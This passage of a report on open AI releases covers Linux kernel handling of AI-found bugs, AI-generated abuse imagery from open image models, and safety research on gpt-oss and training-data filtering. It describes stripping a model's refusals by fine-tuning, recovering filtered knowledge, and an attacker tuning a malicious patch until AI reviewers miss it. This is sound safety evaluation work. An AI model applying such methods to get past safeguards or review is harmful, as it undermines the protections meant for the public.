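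Secrecy also makes the fix worse, because automated systems test many of the fixes posted to public lists before anyone merges them. Rudra (2026) points out in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that a private fix skips those tests and then has to go to the lists anyway.

When Torvalds proposed the rule, Joshua Peisach objected that a bug in public code is still hard to find, and that announcing it tells many people where to look. Tarreau replied that such bugs had stopped being hard to find within the past month (Tarreau, 2026, in *Documentation*). The team had seen about one duplicate a day during the previous week. He had also asked a model on his own computer to search the networking code for one type of bug, and it found a recently published one without a hint.

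His numbers support a weaker claim than the guide's. If the list still received five to ten reports a day, one duplicate a day meant that only 10% to 20% of reports repeated another. The true overlap must be larger, since criminals do not report the bugs they find and some researchers don't report a bug once they see a fix. But many bugs may still have been found by only one person.

Suppose, using invented figures, that researchers find 100 bugs with AI, attackers already know 20 of them, and distributions need five days to prepare an update. If developers publish every fix immediately and attackers understand each one at once, all 100 bugs are open to attack for five days, or 500 bug-days. Under a seven-day embargo, in which distributions prepare their updates privately, attackers can exploit only the 20 bugs they already know, for a total of 140 bug-days. Immediate publication results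 in fewer bug-days only if attackers already know more than 71 of the 100 bugs.

That calculation favours secrecy because it assumes that the distributions hear about the bug in time, that nobody leaks it and that attackers read every public fix. It also leaves out people who update late. A week of secrecy would have made little difference to Pixel 10 owners, whose phones went more than two months without a fix that was already available.

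A fix can reveal the flaw even when its description omits the exploit, as in the Firefox test with GLM-5.3. In a post cited by the security company Penligent, Jeff Kaufman argues that AI weakens both customs for handling bugs. Keeping a bug secret works if nobody else finds it in time, and quietly fixing it in public works if nobody studies the fix in time. Withholding the reproducer mainly slows unskilled attackers. Tarreau considers that worthwhile because he thinks they do the most damage, but withholding it will help less as models get better at writing exploits.

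Kroah-Hartman also argued in the May discussion that a bug found with AI companies' tools is already public, because the companies feed a model's output into later versions or at least monitor it. This is too strong, since a company that can read a conversation has not published it. But the company's access is a reason to keep secret reports away from outside AI services. A draft resolution in the Debian project, reported by LWN, would have prohibited developers from using generative AI with embargoed reports at all.

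The case for the kernel's rule is therefore strongest for bugs that ordinary tools find easily, and it rests as much on the maintainers' workload as on secrecy. In May Torvalds called the private list "almost entirely unmanageable", because reporters could not see what others had already sent. The rule is harder to defend for a flaw that only a restricted model such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find, since few others could have found it. Before the November revision, the Linux kernel documentation's *security bugs* told reporters to treat every AI-found bug as public, even if they had valid reasons to think otherwise. The rule also depends on reporters admitting they used AI, which the maintainers had just concluded many patch authors would not do.

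### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer called Sashiko now reads and comments on each patch proposed on many kernel mailing lists. By the project's own figure, reported in a post on bubbles.town, Sashiko found 53.6% of a set of bugs that people later had to fix. Human reviewers had missed all of those bugs, so finding even half is a substantial gain. But the figure does not include how often Sashiko flags a patch wrongly, and a reviewer that flagged every patch would find 100% of the bugs.

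Fuad Tabba, who works for Google, writes in the conference proposal *Citation Needed* (2026) that in difficult code, Sashiko sometimes invents a detail of how a processor works and confidently reports a bug based on it. Tabba considers such a report worse than a missed bug because it looks real enough that a maintainer must spend time disproving it.

Kicinski announced in August that the networking developers had secured a budget to use Meta's models. They run several frontier models on each patch to filter out invented findings, according to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. This helps if the models make different mistakes, but not against an attacker who first tests a malicious patch on the same models and submits it only when none of them flags it.

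Independent checking matters for honest contributors too. In October Torvalds used Anthropic's Claude Code to help write the code, tests and review for a change that lets programs read files from memory faster. He directed the tool throughout and ended each session with a long clean-up. A model that gets a problem wrong when writing code may get it wrong again when reviewing it, so a test that reproduces a bug is better evidence than the same model's review. Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds "Did What I Preach", Used AI To Make Code Decipherable* describes how, that same week, he used AI to make some obscure code readable and then ran it through a test program. The tests confirmed one reported bug and exposed three more, all dating from 2013.

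Tux Machines' *LWN on Linux Kernel* (2026) notes that kernel developers were debating their dependence on proprietary AI in July 2026. They had previously depended on BitKeeper, a proprietary version control system that exposed the backdoor attempt of 2003. When its owner withdrew the free version in 2005, Torvalds wrote a replacement, Git, within weeks. Volunteers could not replace a frontier model that way. If a company raised its prices or a government ordered it to cut off access, as happened to users of Fable 5 in June, maintainers would lose the model's reviews while patches kept arriving.

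Open-weight models could reduce that risk. Kroah-Hartman already uses AI on his own desktop computer to find bugs, then writes the fixes and takes responsibility for them. His results do not show whether such models can review difficult patches as well as frontier models can.

### Projects that chose otherwise

NetBSD, an open-source operating system with its own kernel, has banned AI-generated code since 2024. The ban lets reviewers reject such patches without arguing about their quality, and it avoids some of the doubt over copyright. The project raised $120,000 in donations against a target of $50,000, according to *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026), although donors may have given for reasons other than the ban.

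NetBSD's ban is no easier to enforce than the Assisted-by tag. A contributor who conceals AI help will probably get away with it if the code looks normal, and fear of rejection is a stronger motive for concealment than embarrassment. The ban also doesn't stop anyone from using AI to search NetBSD's public code for flaws. Torvalds's approach brings more help repairing such flaws, but it also gives maintainers many more submissions to read.

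curl changed the incentives instead. It closed its bug bounty, which paid people who reported security flaws, because of worthless AI reports. This removed the financial reason to send a guess and did not require anyone to detect AI. It may also have discouraged some skilled researchers who relied on the payments. The kernel's demand for a working reproducer is a gentler version of the same idea, since it makes the sender do more of the work.

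### More fixes than reports

Kroah-Hartman told the October summit to expect a heavy flow of patches and reports for about 18 months, after which developers should have fixed most of the bugs. He may be too optimistic, because developers keep writing new code and better models may find bugs that current ones miss.

In November Torvalds reported an early sign of relief from AI bug reports. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026) covers his note on the second test version of Linux 7.4. Small AI fixes made up much of that version. Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, a system for running small programs safely inside the kernel, had told him that AI-written fixes there now outnumbered AI bug reports. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point, but that this might be starting to change. A bug report that comes with a correct fix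 saves a maintainer much of the work, though someone still has to check the fix.

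## Stable Diffusion and abuse imagery made with open image models

People have used Stable Diffusion, an image generator published in August 2022, and similar open models to make sexual images of children. This is one of the best-documented harms from an open release, though nobody knows its full extent. Linux users generally want the version with flaws fixed, but some Stable Diffusion users preferred the early versions because their safeguards were weak.

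### The release, the licence and the filter

Stable Diffusion generates images from written descriptions. Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich developed it, and the startup Stability AI paid for the computing. Stability AI first gave it to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Somebody leaked it before the public release, and ActuIA reported that users of the forum 4chan were already making nude images with it.

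The public release followed on 22 August. Willison (2022) explained that the crucial difference from DALL-E, OpenAI's closed generator, was that "they released the whole thing". Anyone with a good enough graphics card could run the model at home. Stability AI (2023) later told the US Congress that it published its models so that developers could freely adapt them and build new applications.

The release came with two safeguards, a licence and a filter. The licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the model but lists eleven forbidden uses, from giving medical advice to "exploiting, harming or attempting to exploit or harm minors in any way". Anyone who passes on the model, altered or not, must impose the same restrictions. The licence is not open source by the Open Source Initiative's rules because it restricts use.

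Licensors can act only on breaches they know about, and a person can make images on a home computer without sending data to anyone. The licence reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but the licensors had no connection to the downloaded copies. A person willing to risk prison is unlikely to worry about a copyright claim. The restrictions may have more effect on a company that offers the model as a service, since it has customers and a reputation to lose.

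Stable Diffusion's filter was a separate program that checked each finished picture and removed unwanted ones. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* said that users could readily adjust the filter's settings. Users could also turn it off. A closed service runs such a filter on its own computers, where users cannot change it.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British nonprofit that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and has it removed. Its analysts saw their first AI-generated examples in spring 2023. That September they examined a month of posts on one forum on the dark web, which people reach through software that hides their identity.

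The Internet Watch Foundation found 20,254 AI-generated images, according to its report *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023). It set aside 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly not criminal, and twelve analysts spent 87.5 hours assessing the other 11,108. They judged 2,562 to be illegal and realistic enough for British law to treat them like photographs. Another 416 were illegal under a law on drawings and other non-photographic images.

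The later figures come from the IWF's hotline, which combines reports from the public and partner organisations with the analysts' own searches:

| Period | Realistic still images | Videos | Reports containing realistic AI imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month on one forum, 2023 | 2,562 | Not counted | Not counted |
| 2024 | About 7,000 (calculated from the 2025 figures) | 13 | 193 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 | 491 |
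| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not included | Not included |

The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reported that the half-year figure for 2026 is about 40% higher than the total for all of 2025.

The rate of growth depends heavily on what is counted. Between 2024 and 2025, videos rose by 26,385% and reports by 154%, but images and videos together rose by only 14%, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). If the total rose by 14% while videos went from 13 to 3,443, still images must have fallen by about a third. Offenders probably did not make that many fewer images in a year when the tools improved. A single site can hold a large collection, so the annual figure may depend a good deal on which sites the analysts found.

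The total volume of AI-generated abuse imagery is unknown. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is not permitted to investigate private file-sharing networks, encrypted chats or most sites behind a paywall, and nobody can count images that never leave the computer they were made on. Analysts also struggle to tell which images are synthetic. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that they sometimes know only because they recognise the child and know that the scene never happened. They have presumably recorded other AI images as photographs. Of the 449,298 images they identified as criminal in 2025, they recognised about 1% as AI-generated, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

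A small share can still do a lot of harm. Analysts have found models that offenders trained on pictures of known victims, including a woman now in her twenties whose abuse ended when she was eight. Synthetic images can also send investigators looking for children who do not exist.

The counts also don't show how many of the images came from open models, because analysts often cannot tell which model made a picture. *Harm without limits* calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate this material, because the models run privately and nobody moderates them. The IWF's analysts base this partly on what offenders write in dark web forums, which is good evidence about forum users but weaker evidence about others, such as a teenager using a phone app against a classmate.

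### Abuse images in the training data

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained child sexual abuse images. LAION-5B is a public list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. Stability AI helped fund it, and developers trained Stable Diffusion on selections from it.

Most American institutions, including Thiel's team, cannot legally view abuse images, so the researchers used hashing. A program reduces each picture to a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of abuse images that child-protection organisations have already identified. This method, described in the AI Incident Database, finds known images without anyone having to view them but misses images that nobody has catalogued.

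The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports hundreds of known abuse images, while SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) puts the total at more than 1,000. The Stanford team had checked only part of the dataset, so the true number was probably higher. Even 1,000 would be about one in five million of the dataset's images.

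The finding does not prove that these images gave Stable Diffusion its ability to produce abuse imagery, because image models can combine ideas learned from separate, lawful pictures. A developer who removed every abuse image from the training data might still end up with a model that someone could misuse. Removing the images is still necessary because every copy harms the child in it again. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset possessed abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary steps to avoid it.

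LAION's leaders had known of the risk. One wrote in the group's public chat that they had tried to remove such material but could not guarantee they had caught it all. LAION withdrew the dataset after the report and published a cleaned version in August 2024.

Thiel could do this work only because LAION had published its data. Companies with closed image generators rarely let outsiders examine their training data, so it could contain similar images without anyone outside knowing. This is an argument for openness, similar to the claim that many eyes find bugs. But the discovery came 16 months after the release of Stable Diffusion, and cleaning LAION's list would not change the models people had already trained on it.

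### Attempts to undo the release

Stability AI lost control of the next version almost immediately. In October 2022 Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Hugging Face employee julien-c posted a notice in the thread *Legal issue(s)* saying that Stability AI had asked the site to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property, then withdrawn the request. Runway's chief executive replied in the thread that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power.

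One user commenting there predicted that stricter filters in later versions would mainly cause fewer people to upgrade. Stability AI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for version 2.0, released that November. This was a stronger safeguard than the first filter because users could not simply switch it off. But version 1.5 was still available, and Stanford's researchers later identified it as the most popular model for making explicit imagery. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* applies some of its commitments only to versions that the company developed alone, which excludes 1.5.

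After the LAION-5B finding, Thiel proposed that legitimate sites stop offering early versions of Stable Diffusion, especially versions without safeguards that people often used to make abuse images. Fortune (2023) reported that he named Civitai, a site popular with people who make AI pornography. Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained and gave no child-safety reason.

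Within ten days another account had a copy on the same site. In November 2025 Hugging Face showed 2.36 million downloads for that copy, a figure that normally covers the past month and includes automated downloads. A further copy was online in August 2026. The licence allowed these copies because it gave everyone a perpetual and irrevocable right to redistribute the model. Runway therefore could not recall the model on copyright grounds, even from people who obeyed the licence's rules, which included a ban on harming children.

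Hugging Face could still have refused to host the copies. Once a model is released, sites like Hugging Face are the most practical place to control it, since most people download models from a few places. Businesses that those sites depend on can also pressure them. Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people after its payment processors objected, but users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported.

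A ban on one site therefore achieves little unless other large sites adopt it too. If they all did, casual users would find it harder to get such a model, and developers could no longer unknowingly add one to a legitimate product. Committed offenders would be less affected because they can also find models on the dark web, where IWF analysts counted 202 models for making abuse imagery on a single forum in December 2025. No study has measured whether misuse fell after Runway's removal or Civitai's ban.

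### Laws against users and tools

Criminal law can reach people whom a licence cannot, but police still have to find them. British law already prohibited AI-generated abuse imagery, whether realistic or not. The government has now also made it a crime to adapt an AI model to produce such images, or to distribute a model adapted in this way. Developing a model designed to make realistic abuse material carries a sentence of up to five years. This could help police who seize a computer and find the model but no images. The offence concerns models made to produce abuse imagery, so it probably would not cover a general image generator like Stable Diffusion.

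As of March 2026, the United States had no federal law specifically against such models. Prosecutors could charge someone who produced AI abuse images under child-abuse laws if the images showed a real child, or under obscenity law if they did not. One district court had ruled that the Constitution may protect private possession of fully synthetic images, but not their production.

From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The act mainly binds those who supply AI systems or use them professionally. Punishing private users is a matter for national criminal law, and AI-generated abuse imagery was not illegal in every member state when the IWF reviewed the subject. A proposed directive would close this gap in criminal law and could also cover the models, but negotiators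 had not agreed on it as of March 2026.

The ban should be most useful against apps that "undress" people in photographs, because authorities can trace the apps' operators, advertisements and payments, but it cannot remove models already on people's computers.

A tester who gets a model to produce an abuse image has created illegal material, so Britain is giving bodies such as the IWF legal permission to test models before release. Developers have no duty to submit their models, however, and learning that a model fails the test would help most before its weights are public.

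### Grok and the extra harm of openness

Closed services can produce such images too. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, a closed AI service from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and, in some cases, children in photographs. Many of the images appeared publicly on X. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI first limited the feature to paying users, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

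Keeping the weights private did not prevent the abuse, because xAI released the feature without adequate safeguards. An estimate of marginal risk, the harm an open release adds beyond existing tools and closed services, should therefore compare open models with closed services as companies actually run them. If the alternative to an open model is a closed one with poor safeguards, publishing the weights may add little harm of this kind. A closed service that anyone can use from a phone may even do more harm than an open model, since it requires no technical skill or other equipment.

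The scandal also showed two advantages of closed services. The first is that xAI could change Grok for every user at once, even if it acted late and imperfectly, whereas Runway could only delete its own page. The second is that closed services keep records. *Harm without limits* describes dark web offenders warning one another not to use cloud services such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, because the company might trace them. Some forums ban members who try. Careful offenders who make large numbers of images think about this risk, though it may not occur to someone who wants to humiliate a classmate.

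The extra harm of openness is therefore probably greatest for private, repeated production, including new images of known victims. Without open models, these offenders would have to risk using a monitored service or give up some of what they now do. The extra harm is probably smaller for impulsive abuse with an easy app, although some of those apps may run on open models. Report Remove, a service that blocks intimate images of under-18s, received 420 reports from British children about apparently faked or manipulated images in the first part of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The kind of model used cannot be determined from those reports.

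In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added considerably to the risk of non-consensual sexual images, and that still looks right for the original release of Stable Diffusion. A new open image model would add less risk if it were no better than the models offenders already have, but a better one could add a lot. The IWF expects open models to eventually produce images as realistic as those from closed models.

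## gpt-oss and Deep Ignorance, two attempts to make open release safer

Developers cannot recall a model once they have released it openly, but they can delay the release. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, and said it would withhold the full version because people might misuse it. It feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Some researchers thought the delay was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, MIT Technology Review reported in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). OpenAI published a small version in February 2019 and larger ones in May and August. Each stage gave it a chance to stop, and in August it still said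 that misuse of the latest version might change its plans. In November it published the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It admitted that it could not know of every threat and that others could build similar models without its help. The staged release could only have revealed misuse that OpenAI was able to detect and that a smaller version already made possible.

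### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Developers of open models had usually estimated the danger by counting how often a model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI pointed out that these counts describe only the model as released, which an attacker can change. Before the release they therefore trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in dangerous biology and hacking. They call this malicious fine-tuning and did not publish the resulting versions.

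They imagined an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them and still did well on general tests. Then they trained it on expert biology material, letting it search the web. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from security competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden piece of text.

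OpenAI rates a model's biological ability "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so o3 served as a yardstick. Wallace and colleagues also tested three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table combines their results with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

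| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Clearly ahead on one, level or slightly ahead on three |
| Biology tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional hacking challenges | 3 points lower | Not compared |
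| Attacks on five simulated networks, without hints | Both failed every one | Not compared |

None of the models matched the median expert's score of 42% at correcting errors in published laboratory procedures. gpt-oss's true lead over the rival open models was probably smaller than the table shows, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rivals, and the rivals had no web browser in OpenAI's own biology tests.

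OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, an existing open model came close to the fine-tuned model. Both findings supported the decision to publish.

This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it shows only what one team could get the model to do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were simple and they had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their result also covers only the methods available when they ran the tests. Released weights can't be recalled, so an attacker in 2028 can use whatever fine-tuning methods and tools exist by then.

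### What the reviewers wanted changed

OpenAI showed an early draft to three outside reviewers: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

METR (2025) made 17 of the 22, several of them about ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so the claim that o3 and gpt-oss were below High seemed to depend heavily on this one test.

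In response, OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version of ProtocolQA because the earlier version had overstated their performance. It also trained gpt-oss on procedures into which o3 had inserted errors, which gave the model practice at its weakest task. It added a test based on procedures that biologists had written down from their own laboratory work and that were not available online. OpenAI rejected a proposal to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because no other test provided the same warning.

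METR judged that OpenAI had fully met five of its six urgent requests. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it makes this decision "holistically", and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share the thresholds or its reasons for them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 or lower, but not how close either model came to the High threshold.

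The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its account, and OpenAI had METR remove a reference to the confidential draft. The review did not cover the risk that a biology company might spend heavily on retraining gpt-oss for legitimate research and then publish the new weights, allowing an attacker with little money to benefit from the retraining.

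### A baseline that rises with each release

When OpenAI began comparing gpt-oss with other open models on biology, the main rival was DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing, and OpenAI found both competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. These releases lowered the estimated marginal risk of publishing gpt-oss, meaning the harm it would add to what was already available.

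This makes marginal risk awkward to use as a safety standard. Every developer can compare its model with the latest release, so each release makes the next one look harmless. Suppose, with invented scores, that a model becomes seriously useful to a bioterrorist at 70 points and that the best open model scores 40. A regulator permits any release that scores no more than five points above the best open model. Eight successive releases that each add four points would all pass, and the eighth would score 72.

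OpenAI can reasonably reply that withholding gpt-oss would have hindered attackers little, because they could still have downloaded Kimi K2. Besides comparing gpt-oss with rival models, OpenAI required it to stay below High whatever those models could do. A fixed limit like this would stop the eighth release in the example even though the seventh scored 68. Wallace and colleagues recommend looking at absolute as well as marginal risk, so that a series of small increases in risk doesn't end at a dangerous level.

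But a limit helps only if it stays fixed, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether an unpublished limit has changed. It also binds only the company that adopts it. Once a rival has published a model above the limit, a developer that still holds back loses users and makes the world only slightly safer. A limit would have to apply to every developer to stop the drift. This is a good argument for the mandatory testing that Dario Amodei proposes, provided that the pass mark is public.

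The best open models have improved quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on its own simulated networks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025, before it stalled around the eleventh step. AISI's networks differ from OpenAI's, so these results are not directly comparable with the scores of zero from 2025. But by AISI's measurements, the best open models now trail the closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. A developer that promised in 2026 to add little to the abilities of existing open models would therefore be promising much less than OpenAI did in 2025.

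### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

Malicious fine-tuning measures a danger without reducing it. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that developers would then need new safeguards, such as ways to stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks. Most existing safeguards fail to prevent such tuning because developers add them after the model has learned the dangerous material, and the safeguards hide that material rather than remove it.

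O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop the model from learning the material at all. The team, from EleutherAI and AISI, filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms such as "pathogen". More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks.
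2. A small AI model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and rejected those that seemed dangerous.

The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and rejected every document that the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main dataset. O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data.

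The team tested what the models had learned with questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model never saw the choices side by side. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance. These models did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, reading and common sense, although O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

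The team next attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text it had removed. Each fine-tuning step adjusts the weights slightly after the model reads a small batch of text. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training had withstood.

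O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with Circuit Breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous subjects. When they fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, Circuit Breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge. Companies routinely fine-tune open models for their own purposes, so a safeguard that disappears under harmless training would not last long in practice.

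O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is still not much. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, or roughly $100 of computing at an assumed price of $3 an hour for each processor. OpenAI planned for an attacker with at least a million dollars. The two sums are not directly comparable because the models differ greatly in size, but a serious attacker could train for much longer than O'Brien's team did.

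O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to be limited by a lack of suitable training text rather than a lack of computing power. The dataset they used for their attacks and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, even though the dataset contains only a mild substitute for real weapons research. Producing suitable text should be a real obstacle for an amateur, but it would be much easier for a government with its own biologists.

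OpenAI's experience suggests that the filtering has to be thorough. OpenAI too had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, and had cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. A model trained on half the papers on a subject can probably still learn most of it, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* filters aimed to remove nearly all of the papers.

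### Information that somebody hands to the model

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Adding Circuit Breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

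This is a serious weakness now that models routinely search the web. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of gpt-oss's gains in biology to its browsing tool and the removal of its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find a document with a search tool could also read it without the model's help. An expert could, but a novice might need the model to explain the document or connect it with others. Filtering probably helps most when the missing knowledge is hard to find or scattered across many specialist papers.

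The team also tried teaching the models false biology. It had another AI model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors, then added the results to the training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The fake papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Training in removable modules

Filtering withholds knowledge from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. A developer could train one model for the public and another for approved laboratories, but each extra version needs its own expensive training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get all the versions from a single run. Most of the team works at the company AE Studio, and two members are at Anthropic.

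Their method adds several small modules to an ordinary network, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, but the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Most virology-specific knowledge therefore ends up in the module, which the developer can keep for trusted users and remove for everyone else. Letting the shared part learn from more of the virology papers makes the complete model better at virology, but also leaves more virology knowledge in the network after the module is removed.

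Roland and colleagues tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language, in a model with 800 million weights. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering out the same data, and the method required a fifth as much training as five separate models. In tests on models of up to 5 billion weights, removal had a larger effect on the removed subject in larger models. The method also worked much better than filtering when some of the sensitive text was unlabeled, which is likely with data from the web.

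A model can retain some knowledge of a subject after it has been removed. The researchers score what remains as the fraction of the usual training that an ordinary model would need to predict text on the subject equally well. In an early test on children's stories sorted by topic, one topic still scored 0.61 after removal, compared with 0.65 after filtering. Stories on different topics have a lot in common, so a model can learn much about one from the others. The same must be true, to a lesser degree, of virology and the rest of biology.

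The modular models also faced a much weaker attack, since Roland and colleagues fine-tuned them on about half a million tokens and *Deep Ignorance* used some 600 times as many. They expect that with more fine-tuning, an attacker would recover part of the ability, even from a model trained on filtered data. Their results still give *Deep Ignorance* some support from a different team and different data, because filtering and removable modules both resisted fine-tuning much better than attempts to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject.

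In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei cited the modular research as a promising way to improve the safety of open models. For an open release, the developer would have to delete the module from the published files, because users could switch a disabled one back on. Someone could still steal the developer's own copy.

Other researchers are trying to make filtering more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents. It argues for filtering training data because an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. A finer filter might keep the useful parts of a paper that the *Deep Ignorance* filters would discard.

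Casper and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, from choosing training data to monitoring models after release. They found little research on safety tools designed for such models, and they want developers to publish their methods and evaluations as well as their weights. O'Brien and colleagues report that by August 2025 several frontier companies had mentioned filtering harmful data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

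### Dangerous knowledge and dangerous skills

These methods suit dangers that depend on precise facts found in a small share of the training data. Details of how to make a virus more infectious are a good example, because a model can write, translate and program well without them. Nuclear physics may be another, though the evidence there comes only from small models.

The methods have much less effect on how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams whose models sometimes became easier to trick into bad behaviour after the teams filtered out toxic and harmful text. O'Brien's team suspects that a model needs no rare facts to be abusive or comply with a harmful request, and can learn such behaviour from almost any text.

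Hacking is the hardest case, because much of the skill is ordinary programming. Someone who can read code closely enough to repair a flaw can often work out how to exploit it. A developer could filter articles about known attacks out of the training data, but filtering out programming would ruin the model for most of its users.

Roland and colleagues removed a cybersecurity module, but it was trained on academic papers, while the shared network was trained on a large collection of code. They measured how well the model predicted text like the module's training data, which is a poor guide to whether the model could break into a computer. Few attacks require Lisp, so their success with that language leaves the question open.

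The gpt-oss tests also suggest that general skill matters more than specialist knowledge in hacking. Training on hacking challenges barely improved the model's results. Wallace and colleagues found that it usually failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or giving up too soon on a promising approach. Developers are working hard to fix these faults because they also make a model worse at office work and software development. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without being trained to hack.

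Even for biology, a filtered model protects people only while no equally capable unfiltered one is available. When Stability AI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, people who wanted to make such pictures kept using version 1.5. One careless developer could remove the protection by releasing a comparable unfiltered model, and filtering by a single company would then mainly leave its own users with a model that is worse at biology.

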